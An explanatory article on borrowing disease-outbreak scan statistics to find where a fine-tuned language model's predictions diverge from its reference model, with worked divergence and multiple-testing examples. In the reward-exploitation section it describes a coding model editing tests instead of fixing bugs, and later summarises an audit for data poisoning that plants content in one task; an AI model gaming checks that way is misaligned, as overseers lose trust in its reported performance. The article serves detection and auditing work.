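# Finding where a fine-tuned language model differs from its reference with cluster detection statistics

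## What does it mean to ask where a fine-tuned model differs from its reference?

A fine-tuned language model and its reference are two versions of a model, usually from after and before some further training. Asking where they differ means asking on which requests, and at which points in the responses, their predictions differ. Researchers routinely estimate a single overall number for the difference, but locating it is harder. One candidate set of tools comes from epidemiology, where statisticians search maps of case counts for outbreaks.

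A language model continues text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the text so far. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To produce a response, a computer draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special end token. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end token, each given the text before it.

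Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes these distributions. In fine-tuning by imitation, the developer supplies example responses and training makes their tokens more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, each response receives a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded responses more probable. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from a program such as a mathematics checker.

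In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. Here it means any language model, viewed as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The reference model is the model the policy is compared with, typically the same model before fine-tuning, as *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes it. The reference is often used during training too. In the standard method for learning from human preferences, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes, training maximises reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference.

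### Measuring the difference

A divergence is a number for how far apart two distributions are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, define as an average log ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference. In words, draw y from the policy, take the log of the ratio of the two probabilities (which is the difference of their logs), and average over many draws. The outcome y can be one token or a whole response. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and otherwise positive, it has no upper limit, and swapping the two models generally changes its value. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

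The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids some of these problems. It is the mean of the KL divergences from each model's distribution to the average of the two distributions. It is the same in either direction and lies between 0 and log 2, about 0.693 nats. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, uses JS divergence for these reasons and because it stays defined when memory limits allow the researchers to keep only part of each distribution.

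For locating a change, the most useful fact about KL divergence is that it splits up by token. The probability of a response is a product, so the log ratio for the whole response is a sum of log ratios, one per token. Now fix a position and the text before it. Averaged over the policy's choice of next token, the log ratio there is exactly the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Adding up the positions gives

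$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{response}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where x is the prompt, y_{<t} is the response before position t, and T is the response's length. So the KL divergence of whole responses is the expected sum of the per-token KL divergences along responses drawn from the policy. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) gives the algebra line by line for texts of a fixed length, and *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) points out that counting the end token as part of the vocabulary takes care of responses that vary in length.

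The KL identity depends on drawing the text from the policy. If the reference produces the text instead, the sum of the same per-token terms is in general no longer the KL divergence of the responses. The map also changes, since text from the reference may never reach a passage that only the policy would produce. JS divergence has no such identity, because per-token JS values can add up to more than log 2 over a long response, while the JS divergence of the whole response cannot exceed log 2. An evaluator can still map JS values token by token and use their sum as a score, but that sum is not the JS divergence of the whole response.

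We can't compute the KL divergence of whole responses exactly, because that would take a sum over every possible text. At a single position, however, the vocabulary is finite, so we can compute the per-token KL divergence exactly if we have both models' full distributions. Amini and colleagues prove that adding up these exact values along sampled responses gives an estimate that is right on average and never noisier than the common shortcut, which uses only the log ratio of the sampled tokens. The shortcut can also give a negative estimate, although KL divergence is never negative. This is a good reason to record the exact value at each position when mapping where the models differ.

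### Why an average cannot show where the change lies

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. The policy gives the first one a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.5. The KL divergence there is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161=0.368\ \text{nats.}$$

(The shortcut would return 0.588 if the first token came up and −1.609 if the second did. The JS divergence is about 0.102.)

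If that position is in a response of 100 tokens and the models agree everywhere else, the average KL divergence is about 0.0037 nats per token. The average is the same for another 100-token response in which the policy gives the first of the two candidate tokens a probability of 0.543 instead of 0.5 at every position, because each position then has a KL divergence of about 0.0037. The policy differs sharply from the reference at one position in the first response and slightly at every position in the second. Both the averages and the totals match, so measuring them more precisely cannot distinguish the two cases.

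This distinction matters in practice. *Sparse but Critical* found that reinforcement learning often leaves most positions nearly unchanged. Averaging over prompts also hides where the model changed, because a large change on one kind of request in a hundred can have the same average as a small change on all of them.

### Three places to search

An outbreak search starts from a map of districts. *Semantic Scan* (2016), a paper on spotting local events in streams of text, describes the usual set-up, in which every location has an observed and an expected count of cases. The method looks for the group of locations whose observed counts are hardest to explain without a local excess. A scan statistic is the highest score among many candidate regions scored this way, and a cluster is a region with more than its expected share of cases. For language models, the "cases" would be divergence, and the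 map could be any of three things.

The first is the sequence of token positions. This is the closest match to the maps, and sequences were scanned before maps were. *Efficient Regression Models for Scan Statistics* (2026) traces scanning back to work in the 1960s that slid a fixed-length window along a one-dimensional signal and recorded the most extreme stretch. A response is also a one-dimensional signal, with runs of neighbouring tokens as natural regions. But tokens, unlike districts, are ordered, and each distribution depends on everything before it, so one early choice can shape all that follows. Position 40 in one response also doesn't correspond to position 40 in another, whereas a district is the same district every week. *Sparse but Critical* deals with this by dividing each token's index by the length of its response, which lines up beginnings and ends but not much in between.

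Types of prompt are the second place to look. Here a district would be a group of similar requests, say for summaries or for legal advice, and its count would be the divergence on responses to them. Disease counts usually come in predefined regions, such as the census tracts, zip codes and counties that Namjoo, McClelland and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Sampling for Region-Aggregated Spatial Scan Statistics*, but prompts have no natural geography, so the evaluator has to draw the borders. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used 135 ready-made categories for one set of prompts. For two other sets, they used software to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and grouped the prompts whose numbers were close. They chose the number of groups based on the size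 of the set and how much detail they wanted. A different number would have produced different groups, and possibly changed which groups were neighbours.

An evaluator can also tabulate divergence by template, just as epidemiologists tabulate cases by district. A template is the fixed text and special tokens around a user's request, such as a standing instruction at the top and a marker that opens the user's turn. Templates are discrete choices, with nothing halfway between two of them and no obvious sense in which a third is nearby. A scan therefore can't draw regions around neighboring templates and can only try one template, or one combination, at a time. However, the evaluator can run the same request through every template, whereas epidemiologists can't observe the same patients in every district.

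All three maps lack a population from which to calculate an expected count. When mapping cases by district, a district with twice as many people should have about twice as many cases. More tokens also give more total divergence, but the number of tokens isn't enough to set the expected amount, because some positions leave room for many continuations and others for hardly any. The expected amount has to come from another source, perhaps another fine-tuned model known to be harmless.

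### Reward exploitation and formatting artifacts

Suppose a cluster does turn up. It might matter a great deal or not at all.

Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, means gaining reward through a flaw in how the reward is measured, without doing the intended task better. For example, a coding model that earns reward when a program passes its tests might edit the tests instead of fixing the bug. Wang and colleagues list test rewriting among the exploits of models that can use tools.

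A formatting artifact is a difference in layout, wording or answer convention that changes the measurements but does not come from exploiting the reward. Suppose the reference ends a sum with "The answer is 12" and the fine-tuned model puts 12 in a box. The arithmetic is the same, but the two models give very different probabilities to the token that opens the box. *Sparse but Critical* found that divergence rises a little towards the end of responses, and links the rise to answer formatting and to when the model stops. In *CANARY* (2026), which looks for contaminated fine-tuning data, the end token and style dominate the raw difference in token scores between the tuned and base models.

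An evaluator wants to tell the two apart because they call for different responses. Exploitation means that the reward has overstated how good the model is, and the developer needs to repair the reward and probably retrain. An artifact may need nothing beyond a small fix to the script that reads the answers. The size of the divergence is a poor guide. Take two-token positions again. If the policy opens a box with probability 0.99 where the reference would with probability 0.01, the KL divergence is about 4.5 nats. If the policy starts to edit a test with probability 0.05 where the reference would with probability 0.01, it is about 0.04. The harmless change is about a hundred times larger. (The line between the two is not always clean either, since a reward that favours certain layouts makes formatting itself the exploit.)

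### Looking in many places at once

A scan checks many places, and some will seem unusual by chance. Statisticians have standard terms for describing how to control these false positives.

A null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to reject, usually that nothing of interest is going on. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a model asked to summarise a famous novel goes over 100 words at most 20% of the time. A p-value measures the evidence against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value falls at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, and likewise for any other level.

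The null hypothesis that the two models are identical is false after almost any fine-tuning, so we learn almost nothing by rejecting it. A search for where they differ needs a null hypothesis closer to "divergence in this region is no higher than expected", and defining the expected level raises the problem of the missing population again.

If an evaluator tests 100 regions at the 5% level and the models don't differ in any of them, about five will look significant, and the probability of at least one false finding is over 99%, assuming the tests are independent and exactly calibrated. That probability is the family-wise error rate. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) keeps it at or below 5% within each group of related tests with the Holm correction, a standard adjustment of the p-values. A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false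 findings among those reported. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) does this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is also standard. The false discovery rate suits an evaluator who plans to read through every flagged region and can tolerate one false lead in ten, but an evaluator who would delay a release over a single flag probably wants to control the family-wise rate.

Without such control, many of the findings can be false. Madras and colleagues measured the false discovery rates of several methods that use a language model to look for patterns in another model's behaviour, and got values from 0.4 to 0.95.

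### Direct and related evidence

Searches of preprints and the web in early December 2026 found no study that runs an outbreak-style scan on the divergence between a policy and its reference. The searches did not cover the medical literature, so an obscure example may exist. For now, there is no direct evidence, only evidence from related tasks.

Some of that work uses scans, but on other data. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) locates the stretches of a text that carry a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of tokens, and *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares several scans for a similar purpose. Per-token watermark scores have a known distribution on unmarked text, whatever the language model's probabilities are. This is a big advantage, because divergence has no such ready-made baseline.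 *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) scans a model's internal activity, and its "reference" is a set of sentences rather than a second model. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from disease surveillance to monitor reports of AI incidents.

Other work compares two models without scanning. *Features as Rewards* (2026) measures the KL divergence between a trained policy and its base model separately on correct and on hallucinated names and facts, so the regions are fixed in advance. Pope and colleagues test each group of prompts separately for differences, using a language model's ratings of the responses, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

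The most similar work is probably *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), which describes an audit for detecting poisoned fine-tuning data. They took 108 copies of a Llama model, each fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10 to 50 that planted chosen content in the answers to one target task. For each copy, they averaged the JS divergence from the base model over each task's prompts and ranked the 141 tasks by that average. The target task ranked in the top three for 73 of the 108 models but first for only 12. In the other 96, one of the same two tasks ranked first, for reasons unrelated to the poisoning.

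The ranking involves no significance test and produces a top three even for clean models, so Sun and colleagues add a second stage that searches the responses for suspicious repeated strings. The search flagged one of 30 clean models when they ran it on only the three top-ranked tasks, and 21 when they ran it on all 141 tasks.

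## How does a scan statistic find an outbreak?

An outbreak scan ranks the regions of a map by how far their case counts exceed expectation, then calculates how high the top score would be if there were no outbreak. Sun and colleagues' ranking of tasks included only the first step. Statisticians took several decades to develop the second.

An earlier approach was to test districts one at a time. *An up-to-date review of scan statistics* (Abolhassani and Prates, 2021) describes a 1959 study of brain tumours in which Choynowski calculated how surprising each city's count was. Running so many separate tests produces false alarms, and the approach can't find a cluster that straddles a city boundary. In 1987 Openshaw and colleagues drew circles of increasing size around the points of a grid and plotted every circle with a significant excess of cases. The circles could cross boundaries, but the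 method tested so many of them that it marked clusters even on maps where the cases fell at random.

Scan statistics treat the whole search as a single test. Costa and Kulldorff (2009), in *Applications of Spatial Scan Statistics*, trace the spatial version to Joseph Naus, who in 1965 slid a rectangle of fixed size over a square and recorded the largest number of points it contained. He derived bounds on the probability that randomly scattered points would give a maximum that large. Turnbull and colleagues (1990) let the expected number of cases follow the population, and Loader (1991) let the rectangle change size. Kulldorff and Nagarwalla (1995), in *Spatial disease clusters*, scored each region with a likelihood ratio so that large and small regions could be compared. Kulldorff's general version (1997) works with any collection of windows of varying size.

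### Scoring a region

The scan starts from each district's observed and expected counts. The expected count can come from the district's population or from past data, such as the average over the last few weeks.

The next step is to choose the candidate regions. Neill and Moore, in *Anomalous Spatial Cluster Detection*, recommend overlapping regions that cover the whole map, since a cluster split between two regions is hard to detect. They usually lay a grid over the map and take every rectangle on it, partly because wind and water can stretch a disease cluster into a shape that no circle fits. A scan with too few regions misses clusters that match none of them, but adding regions makes a high score by chance more likely, so a real cluster has to score higher to stand out. This problem is greatest for searches over arbitrary subsets of districts, which consider the most regions. Abolhassani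 and Prates note that scans also tend to find clusters where the map has many small districts. An evaluator who splits coding prompts into fifty groups and legal prompts into two should expect the same bias towards coding.

To score a region, the scan compares two hypotheses about its counts. Under the null hypothesis, each count follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the expected count. (The Poisson distribution describes how many independent, individually unlikely events happen in a given period, and its variance equals its mean.) Under the alternative, an outbreak multiplies every mean inside the region by a factor q greater than 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the null.

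The algebra is short. For a Poisson mean m, the log probability of a count c is c log m − m, plus a term that doesn't involve m. Raising the mean from b to qb therefore adds c log q − (q − 1)b. Summed over the region's districts, with C observed and B expected cases in total, this is C log q − (q − 1)B. Nobody knows q, so the scan uses the value that fits best, C/B. Substituting it gives the log of the expectation-based Poisson score:

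$$F_{\mathrm{EBP}}(S)=C\log\frac{C}{B}+B-C\quad\text{if } C>B,\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With 25 cases against 10 expected, the score is 25 log 2.5 − 15, or about 7.9. This means the counts are about 2,700 times as probable under the best-fitting outbreak as under no outbreak. Five cases against two expected give the same ratio but a score of only 1.6, because small counts reach that ratio by chance much more often.

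The score also shows why it helps to pool neighbours. A district with 16 cases against 10 expected scores 1.5, so a method that tests each district alone would probably dismiss it. Four such districts side by side have 64 cases against 40 expected and score 6.1 as one region.

Kulldorff's score compares the region with everything outside it. Its null hypothesis is that a single unknown rate applies across the map, and its alternative is that the rate is higher inside the region than outside. In logarithms,

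$$F_{\mathrm{K}}(S)=C_{\mathrm{in}}\log\frac{C_{\mathrm{in}}}{B_{\mathrm{in}}}+C_{\mathrm{out}}\log\frac{C_{\mathrm{out}}}{B_{\mathrm{out}}}-C_{\mathrm{all}}\log\frac{C_{\mathrm{all}}}{B_{\mathrm{all}}}$$

if the ratio of observed to expected cases is higher inside than outside, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the district with 25 cases is one of ten, each with 10 expected cases, and the other nine have 90 cases between them. Kulldorff's score for the district is then about 6.8, slightly below the expectation-based 7.9, because the extra cases also raise the overall rate.

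### When every district rises

Now suppose all ten districts have 20 cases instead of 10. The ratio is 2 both inside and outside every region, so Kulldorff's score is zero for every region. The expectation-based score is 3.9 for a single district and 38.6 for the whole map. Neill (2009), in *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, points out that Kulldorff's score can't detect a uniform increase.

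This matters for language models because fine-tuning can easily change a model everywhere. Suppose an evaluator has ten groups of prompts and has measured the expected divergence for each on a harmless fine-tuned model. To simplify the arithmetic, we can treat divergence as a count with an expected value of 10 per group. The suspect model has 20 in nine of the groups and 30 in the tenth. The expectation-based score is 13.0 for the tenth group alone but 45.8 for all ten together, so a scan that allows all ten as a region would report all ten. This correctly shows that the model has changed more than expected, but it doesn't help locate the unusual group. Kulldorff's score is highest for the tenth group, which is the right place, though the signal is weak at 1.9.

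Kulldorff's score therefore looks like the better choice for locating a difference, with the average divergence reported next to it to cover the uniform part. However, Kulldorff's score can flag a group where nothing unusual happened if the counts elsewhere are lower than expected. For example, if the tenth group has exactly the expected 10 and the other nine have only 5 each, the tenth group's score is 1.7.

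Divergence also isn't really a count, because an evaluator can choose its unit, while cases of a disease come only in whole people. Both Poisson scores grow in proportion to their inputs, so measuring divergence in bits instead of nats would multiply every score by 1.44. The unit doesn't change the ranking of regions, but because of it an evaluator can't interpret a divergence score as a log likelihood ratio or judge it against simulated Poisson counts. Neill and Moore also derive a score from the normal distribution, which uses a separate variance for each district. This score suits divergence better, provided the evaluator has enough data to estimate the variances.

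### From the highest score to a p-value

If an epidemiologist had named the district with 25 cases in advance, the p-value would be the probability of 25 or more cases when the mean is 10, which is about 1 in 21,000. But a scan picks the highest score from many regions. The grid in Neill's experiments, for example, contains 10,000 rectangles, many of which cover nearly the same districts. A correction that treated them as 10,000 separate tests would be far too strict, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of the maximum score except in the simplest cases.

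Kulldorff's method gets the distribution by simulation. A computer generates R artificial maps under the null hypothesis, runs the same scan on each one, and keeps each map's highest score. If R_beat of these maxima exceed the real map's highest score, then

$$p=\frac{R_{\mathrm{beat}}+1}{R+1}.$$

With 999 artificial maps, 30 of which beat the real one, the p-value is 31/1000, or 0.031.

The formula counts the real map as one more map from the same source. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* (Abrams, Kleinman and Kulldorff, 2010) explains the logic with 19 artificial maps. If the null hypothesis is true, all 20 maps come from the same process, so each is equally likely to have the highest maximum, and the probability that the real map has it is exactly 1/20. This holds for any number of regions, however much they overlap, because every artificial map goes through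 the same search as the real one. Reporting a cluster only when p is at most 0.05 therefore keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%.

With R simulated maps, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(R + 1), which is a problem for daily scanning. Abrams and colleagues note that scanning daily at a 5% level gives a false alarm about every 20 days, more than health departments can investigate. Limiting false alarms to one in ten years requires a level of 1/3650, for which they suggest at least 99,999 simulated maps. Their shortcut is to simulate a modest number of maps and fit a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for maxima, to the highest score from each. The fit needs only the mean and standard deviation of those scores, and the p-value is the area under the curve beyond the real map's score. They checked the shortcut against 100 million simulated maps of 245 counties in the northeastern United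 States. Rejection rates from the Gumbel curve centred on the intended levels, while normal, lognormal and gamma curves gave p-values that were too small.

All of this depends on the artificial maps resembling real maps without an outbreak. Real data often fail that condition.

### Twelve scans on real health data

Neill tested the condition, and the scores themselves, on four sets of daily counts from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. One recorded emergency department visits for respiratory complaints in 88 zip codes. The others recorded sales of thermometers, cough and cold medicine, and anti-fever medicine in 58 zip codes. He compared twelve methods, pairing each of three scores (Kulldorff's, the expectation-based Poisson score and an expectation-based normal score) with each of four ways of forecasting the expected counts. All four started from a 28-day average, and three also corrected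 for the day of the week, the season, or both.

He then added simulated outbreaks to the real counts. Each lasted a week and grew steadily. Small outbreaks covered 1 to 10 zip codes, medium ones 10 to 20, and large ones the whole county. He simulated 1,000 outbreaks of each size in each dataset, 12,000 in all. To compare the methods fairly, he set each one's alarm threshold so that the real counts alone would trigger about one alarm a month.

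The table gives Neill's results for the two Poisson scores with the plain 28-day average. Each pair lists the result for Kulldorff's score first and the expectation-based score second. A missed outbreak counts as taking seven days to detect.

| Data | Mean daily count | Large outbreaks detected | Days to detect small outbreaks | Days without an added outbreak with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
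| Emergency visits | 34 | 35.4% / 100% | 3.67 / 3.19 | 4.6% / 6.8% |
| Thermometers | 41 | 12.8% / 99.5% | 4.06 / 3.60 | 14.1% / 16.2% |
| Cough and cold medicine | 2,428 | 14.8% / 87.5% | 2.33 / 4.13 | 54.4% / 51.7% |
| Anti-fever medicine | 1,322 | 10.6% / 99.4% | 3.00 / 3.87 | 35.8% / 40.3% |

The results for county-wide outbreaks agree with the algebra. Kulldorff's score missed most of these outbreaks in every dataset, and its best result with any forecast was 61%, for cough and cold medicine. In the two datasets with low counts, its performance dropped sharply when outbreaks covered more than a third of the zip codes. In the two with high counts, it beat the expectation-based score until outbreaks covered about two-thirds of the zip codes.

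For small outbreaks, which score detects faster depends on the data. Kulldorff's score was slower than the expectation-based score for emergency visits and thermometer sales, but faster for sales of both medicines. Part of its lead for cough and cold medicine came from the poor forecast, since a seasonal correction cut the expectation-based score's detection time from 4.13 to 2.83 days. Kulldorff's score compares inside a region with outside it, so it is less sensitive to a forecast that is wrong everywhere by the same factor. This is an advantage for language models too, because a good forecast of harmless divergence will be hard to obtain.

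Neill recommends the expectation-based score for finding large outbreaks or when counts are low. His evidence covers one county and a simple type of simulated outbreak, and three of the four datasets are sales from the same period. The ranking of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than the exact number of days.

### Thresholds from quiet days

The table's last column is the most worrying for an evaluator. Neill used 100 artificial maps per day to compute p-values on the original data. If the simulations were realistic, about 5% of days should have had a p-value below 0.05. The two Poisson scores came close to 5% for emergency visits. For the three sales datasets, the share of such days ranged from 11% to 57% across all twelve methods.

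Sales vary far more than Poisson counts do. Total daily sales of cough and cold medicine had a standard deviation of 923, compared with about 49 for a Poisson count with the same mean. Seasons and days of the week explain part of the extra variation, and the forecasts remove some of that part. The remaining variation still makes ordinary days look extreme compared with the artificial maps.

A stricter p-value doesn't fully fix this. Neill found the p-value cutoff that would give one false alarm a month and compared it with a cutoff on the score itself. The expectation-based scan with the plain average took 6.36 days to detect medium outbreaks in the cough and cold data with the p-value cutoff, and 4.16 days with the score cutoff. So many ordinary days had the lowest possible p-value, 1/101, that the p-value couldn't separate them from outbreaks. With 1,000 artificial maps, detection still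 took 6.17 days. The Gumbel shortcut removed most of the extra delay but rarely beat the score cutoff, which needs no simulation.

Neill therefore recommends setting the threshold from past data. The analyst runs the scan on each past day without a known outbreak, records the highest score, and picks a threshold that only the desired share of these scores exceed. For the expectation-based score with the plain average, limiting false alarms to one a month required a threshold of 6.7 for emergency visits and 68.6 for cough and cold medicine. The district with a score of 7.9 would set off an alarm in the emergency visit data but not in the medicine data.

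For this method, Neill advises using at least a year of history, so that the data include holidays and every season. The history must be free of real outbreaks, or the threshold will be too high. When there is little or no history, he recommends simulation with the Gumbel shortcut, and warns that the cutoff may have to be much lower than 0.05. Simulation is also the natural choice when the null model accurately describes the data.

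For a language model, the equivalent of a "quiet day" is a fine-tuned model that the evaluator knows to be harmless. Each harmless model requires a training run and provides only one highest score. Abrams and colleagues' argument about ranks still applies, so if a suspect model is no different in kind from 19 harmless ones, it has the highest score of the 20 with probability 1/20. But the harmless models have to match the suspect in everything that affects divergence, such as the amount of training and the type of data, and with only 19 of them the test can't use a significance level stricter than 5%. Sun and colleagues had 30 clean models, which would allow a level of about 3%. A year of daily counts gives a health department more than ten times as many comparisons with almost no extra work.

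### Testing a cluster that someone has already noticed

People often run a scan only after an alarm. *The Cancer-Cluster Myth* (Gawande, 1999) describes an alarm in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where a local artist learned in 1990 of seven brain cancer cases in a small part of the town's Western Area. Residents feared that radioactive emissions or waste from the town's nuclear weapons laboratory were to blame.

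State researchers then examined the cancer registry. Athas and Key (1993), in *Los Alamos Cancer Rate Study*, found that the county's rate of brain and nervous system cancer in the mid-to-late 1980s was 70–80% above the state and national rates. The Western Area had the highest rate of the county's five census tracts for 1980–1990, but that rate was based on three cases. They could not rule out chance as the explanation for either the county's high rate or the Western Area's.

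An ordinary significance test would have been misleading here. Someone chose Los Alamos because it had many cases, so testing those cases uses the same evidence to form the hypothesis and to confirm it. Kulldorff (1997) and his co-authors call this preselection bias in a paper on evaluating areas with an apparent excess of disease. Their remedy is to scan a larger area that contains the suspicious one, without specifying the suspicious area in advance.

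In *Evaluating cluster alarms*, Kulldorff, Athas and colleagues (1998) applied this remedy to Los Alamos. They added time to the scan, so each candidate region was a cylinder with a circle on the map as its base and a run of years as its height. The data covered 1,175 cases in 32 New Mexico counties from 1973 to 1991. The test compares the excess in Los Alamos with the highest score from anywhere in the state, in any run of years, on each artificial map. This is the right comparison because residents of any other town could have raised the same alarm about their own cases. The excess was not statistically significant.

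This result doesn't prove that the cases had no common cause, because a scan has little power with so few cases. But Costa and Kulldorff describe a scan of 84 British cases of variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, the human form of mad cow disease, that found one significant cluster of only five cases. Investigators identified a local butcher's shop as the likely source. Costa and Kulldorff also describe a Swedish study of childhood leukaemia in which a cluster that had alarmed the press was not significant and ranked below three others on the map. The National Cancer Institute's *SaTScan* page lists checking reported clusters among the purposes of SaTScan, the free scanning program that Kulldorff developed.

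An evaluator of language models can make the same mistake. Suppose someone notices a strange answer to a tax question, gathers the tax prompts, and finds high divergence on them. If the test includes the responses that raised the suspicion, its p-value is too low. Scanning all the groups of prompts would correct for this. Unlike an epidemiologist, the evaluator can instead write new tax prompts, sample new responses, and run one ordinary test on them, without correcting for the other groups.

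### Clusters that the background explains

Even a correct scan shows only that the counts don't fit the expected background. In *Space-Time Clusters with Flexible Shapes*, Iyengar scanned the same New Mexico data after adjusting for age and sex but without removing the statewide trend over time. The scan found a cluster of 16 counties in 1985–1989 with a p-value of 0.013. Iyengar did not intend the analysis as a public health investigation and warns against comparing it directly with the 1998 study, because the search also differed. Still, a rise across the whole state can look like a cluster in time if the expected counts don't account for it.

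Iyengar's results also suggest that a more flexible search can weaken the evidence for a cluster. With a finer grid of centres, the best cylinder had a p-value of 0.004. A pyramid, which can grow, shrink and move over the years, had a p-value of 0.038 on the same data. After a further adjustment for ethnicity, the p-values were 0.01 and 0.054, so the pyramid was no longer significant at the 5% level. The pyramid's greater flexibility may explain its higher p-values, although Iyengar notes that the search may not have found the best pyramid.

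Age is the standard example of a background that creates clusters. Older people get more cancer, and Costa and Kulldorff warn that a scan that ignores age will therefore find significant clusters wherever many older people live. The excess of cases in these places is real, but it is not evidence of a local hazard.

Gómez-Rubio, Moraga and colleagues show in *DClusterm* how adjustment changes a map of leukaemia in upstate New York. Without adjustment, their most significant cluster covered 39 census tracts and had a p-value of about 0.00006. That cluster disappeared when they adjusted for the share of residents aged 65 or over, the share who owned their homes, and closeness to sites that used the solvent trichloroethylene. Two others remained, one of them slightly smaller. The lost cluster was an artifact of who lives where rather than of faulty reporting, but it would be wrong to call it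 entirely harmless, because the solvent was a suspected cause of the leukaemia. Adjusting for a suspected cause can therefore remove the cluster that an investigator hopes to find.

Faults in the data need different treatment. Neill and Moore deal with missing data before the scan and afterwards filter out clusters that come from a single location. For a language model, this might mean discarding responses cut short by a length limit and checking whether one odd prompt accounts for a whole group's score. Both steps can use the existing score function, but someone has to look at the responses behind the cluster.

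## Does a significant cluster show where the difference lies?

Suppose a scan of 40 groups of prompts finds a cluster of eight neighbouring groups with a p-value of 0.01. An evaluator could draw three conclusions, each stronger than the last. The existence claim is that divergence is higher than expected in at least one of the 40 groups. The region claim is that this is true of at least one of the eight, and the pointwise claim is that it is true of all eight. The existence claim may be enough to justify delaying a release, but a developer who rewrites the training data for all eight groups is relying on the pointwise claim.

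The p-value directly supports only the existence claim, because the artificial maps used to compute it have no excess anywhere. The expectation-based score also supports the region claim, provided that an excess in one group doesn't alter the counts in the others. That score uses only the counts inside a region, so a region with no real excess scores as it would on an artificial map, and the probability that any such region passes the 5% threshold is at most 5%. Kulldorff's score doesn't guarantee this, because low counts outside a region can raise the region's score. Neither score supports the pointwise claim, because both pool the counts in a region, and two groups with a large excess can make a cluster of eight groups significant.

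### Correcting ten separate tests

To draw a conclusion about each group, an evaluator has to test each one and correct for the number of tests. Suppose five of ten groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.03, and the other five have p-values above 0.2. Without a correction, the first five would be significant at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a p-value has to be at most 0.005. This works because the probability that at least one of ten events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, here ten times 0.5%, or 5%. Only the group with a p-value of 0.001 passes.

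The Holm correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never yields fewer findings. Here it stops at 0.008, which is above 0.05/9, so it also yields one finding.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. As Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, sets out, it compares the k-th smallest of m p-values with k × 0.05/m, finds the largest k that passes, and reports everything up to that rank. The fourth p-value, 0.019, is below 0.020 and no later one passes, so the procedure reports four findings. (If the second p-value had been 0.011, just above its own threshold, it would still have been among the four.)

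| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter version divides these last thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93, and yields only one finding.

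The simulated maximum applies the outbreak scan's method to individual tests. It simulates many datasets with no effect, records the most extreme test result in each, and uses the 95th percentile of those results as the cutoff for every test. If the ten tests are independent, the p-value cutoff is about 0.0051 and the method reports one finding. If they overlap enough to behave like two independent tests, the cutoff is about 0.025, and the method reports the same four groups as Benjamini–Hochberg while keeping the family-wise error rate at 5%.

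The simulated maximum also suits an evaluator with few harmless models for comparison. With only 19, no group's p-value can fall below 0.05, so no group can be significant after a Bonferroni correction once there are two to test. The single test on the highest score can still reach 0.05.

### Weak and strong control

A procedure strongly controls the family-wise error rate if it keeps the rate at or below 5% no matter which null hypotheses are true. Control is weak if this is guaranteed only when all of them are true. Bonferroni, Holm and the simulated maximum have strong control, so they support claims about individual groups, while Benjamini–Hochberg has only weak control.

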